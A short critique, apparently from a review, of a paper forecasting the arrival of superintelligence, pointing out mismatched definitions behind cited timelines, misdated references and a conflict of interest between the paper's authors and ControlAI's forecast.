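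The mixture is easier to miss because Amadori and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that surpasses the brightest human minds across all domains, "or even" the combined intelligence of humanity. Powerful AI nearly meets the lower standard, so using Amodei's date for superintelligence is a small error by that standard, but it could arrive years before AI that meets the higher one. Aschenbrenner's date is too early for superintelligence by either standard, unless takeoff is almost instant.

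The reference list also dates *AI 2027* and *Keep the Future Human* to 2024, although both came out in the spring of 2025. For a forecast of events two years away, that error greatly misstates how much the author knew at the time. The paper relies on METR's time horizons for its account of recent progress, and one of its four authors is Miotti, whose organisation, ControlAI, published *A Narrow Path*. The paper's "2026 to 2029" and ControlAI's "2027 to 2039" are therefore poor independent evidence for each other, even where they overlap.
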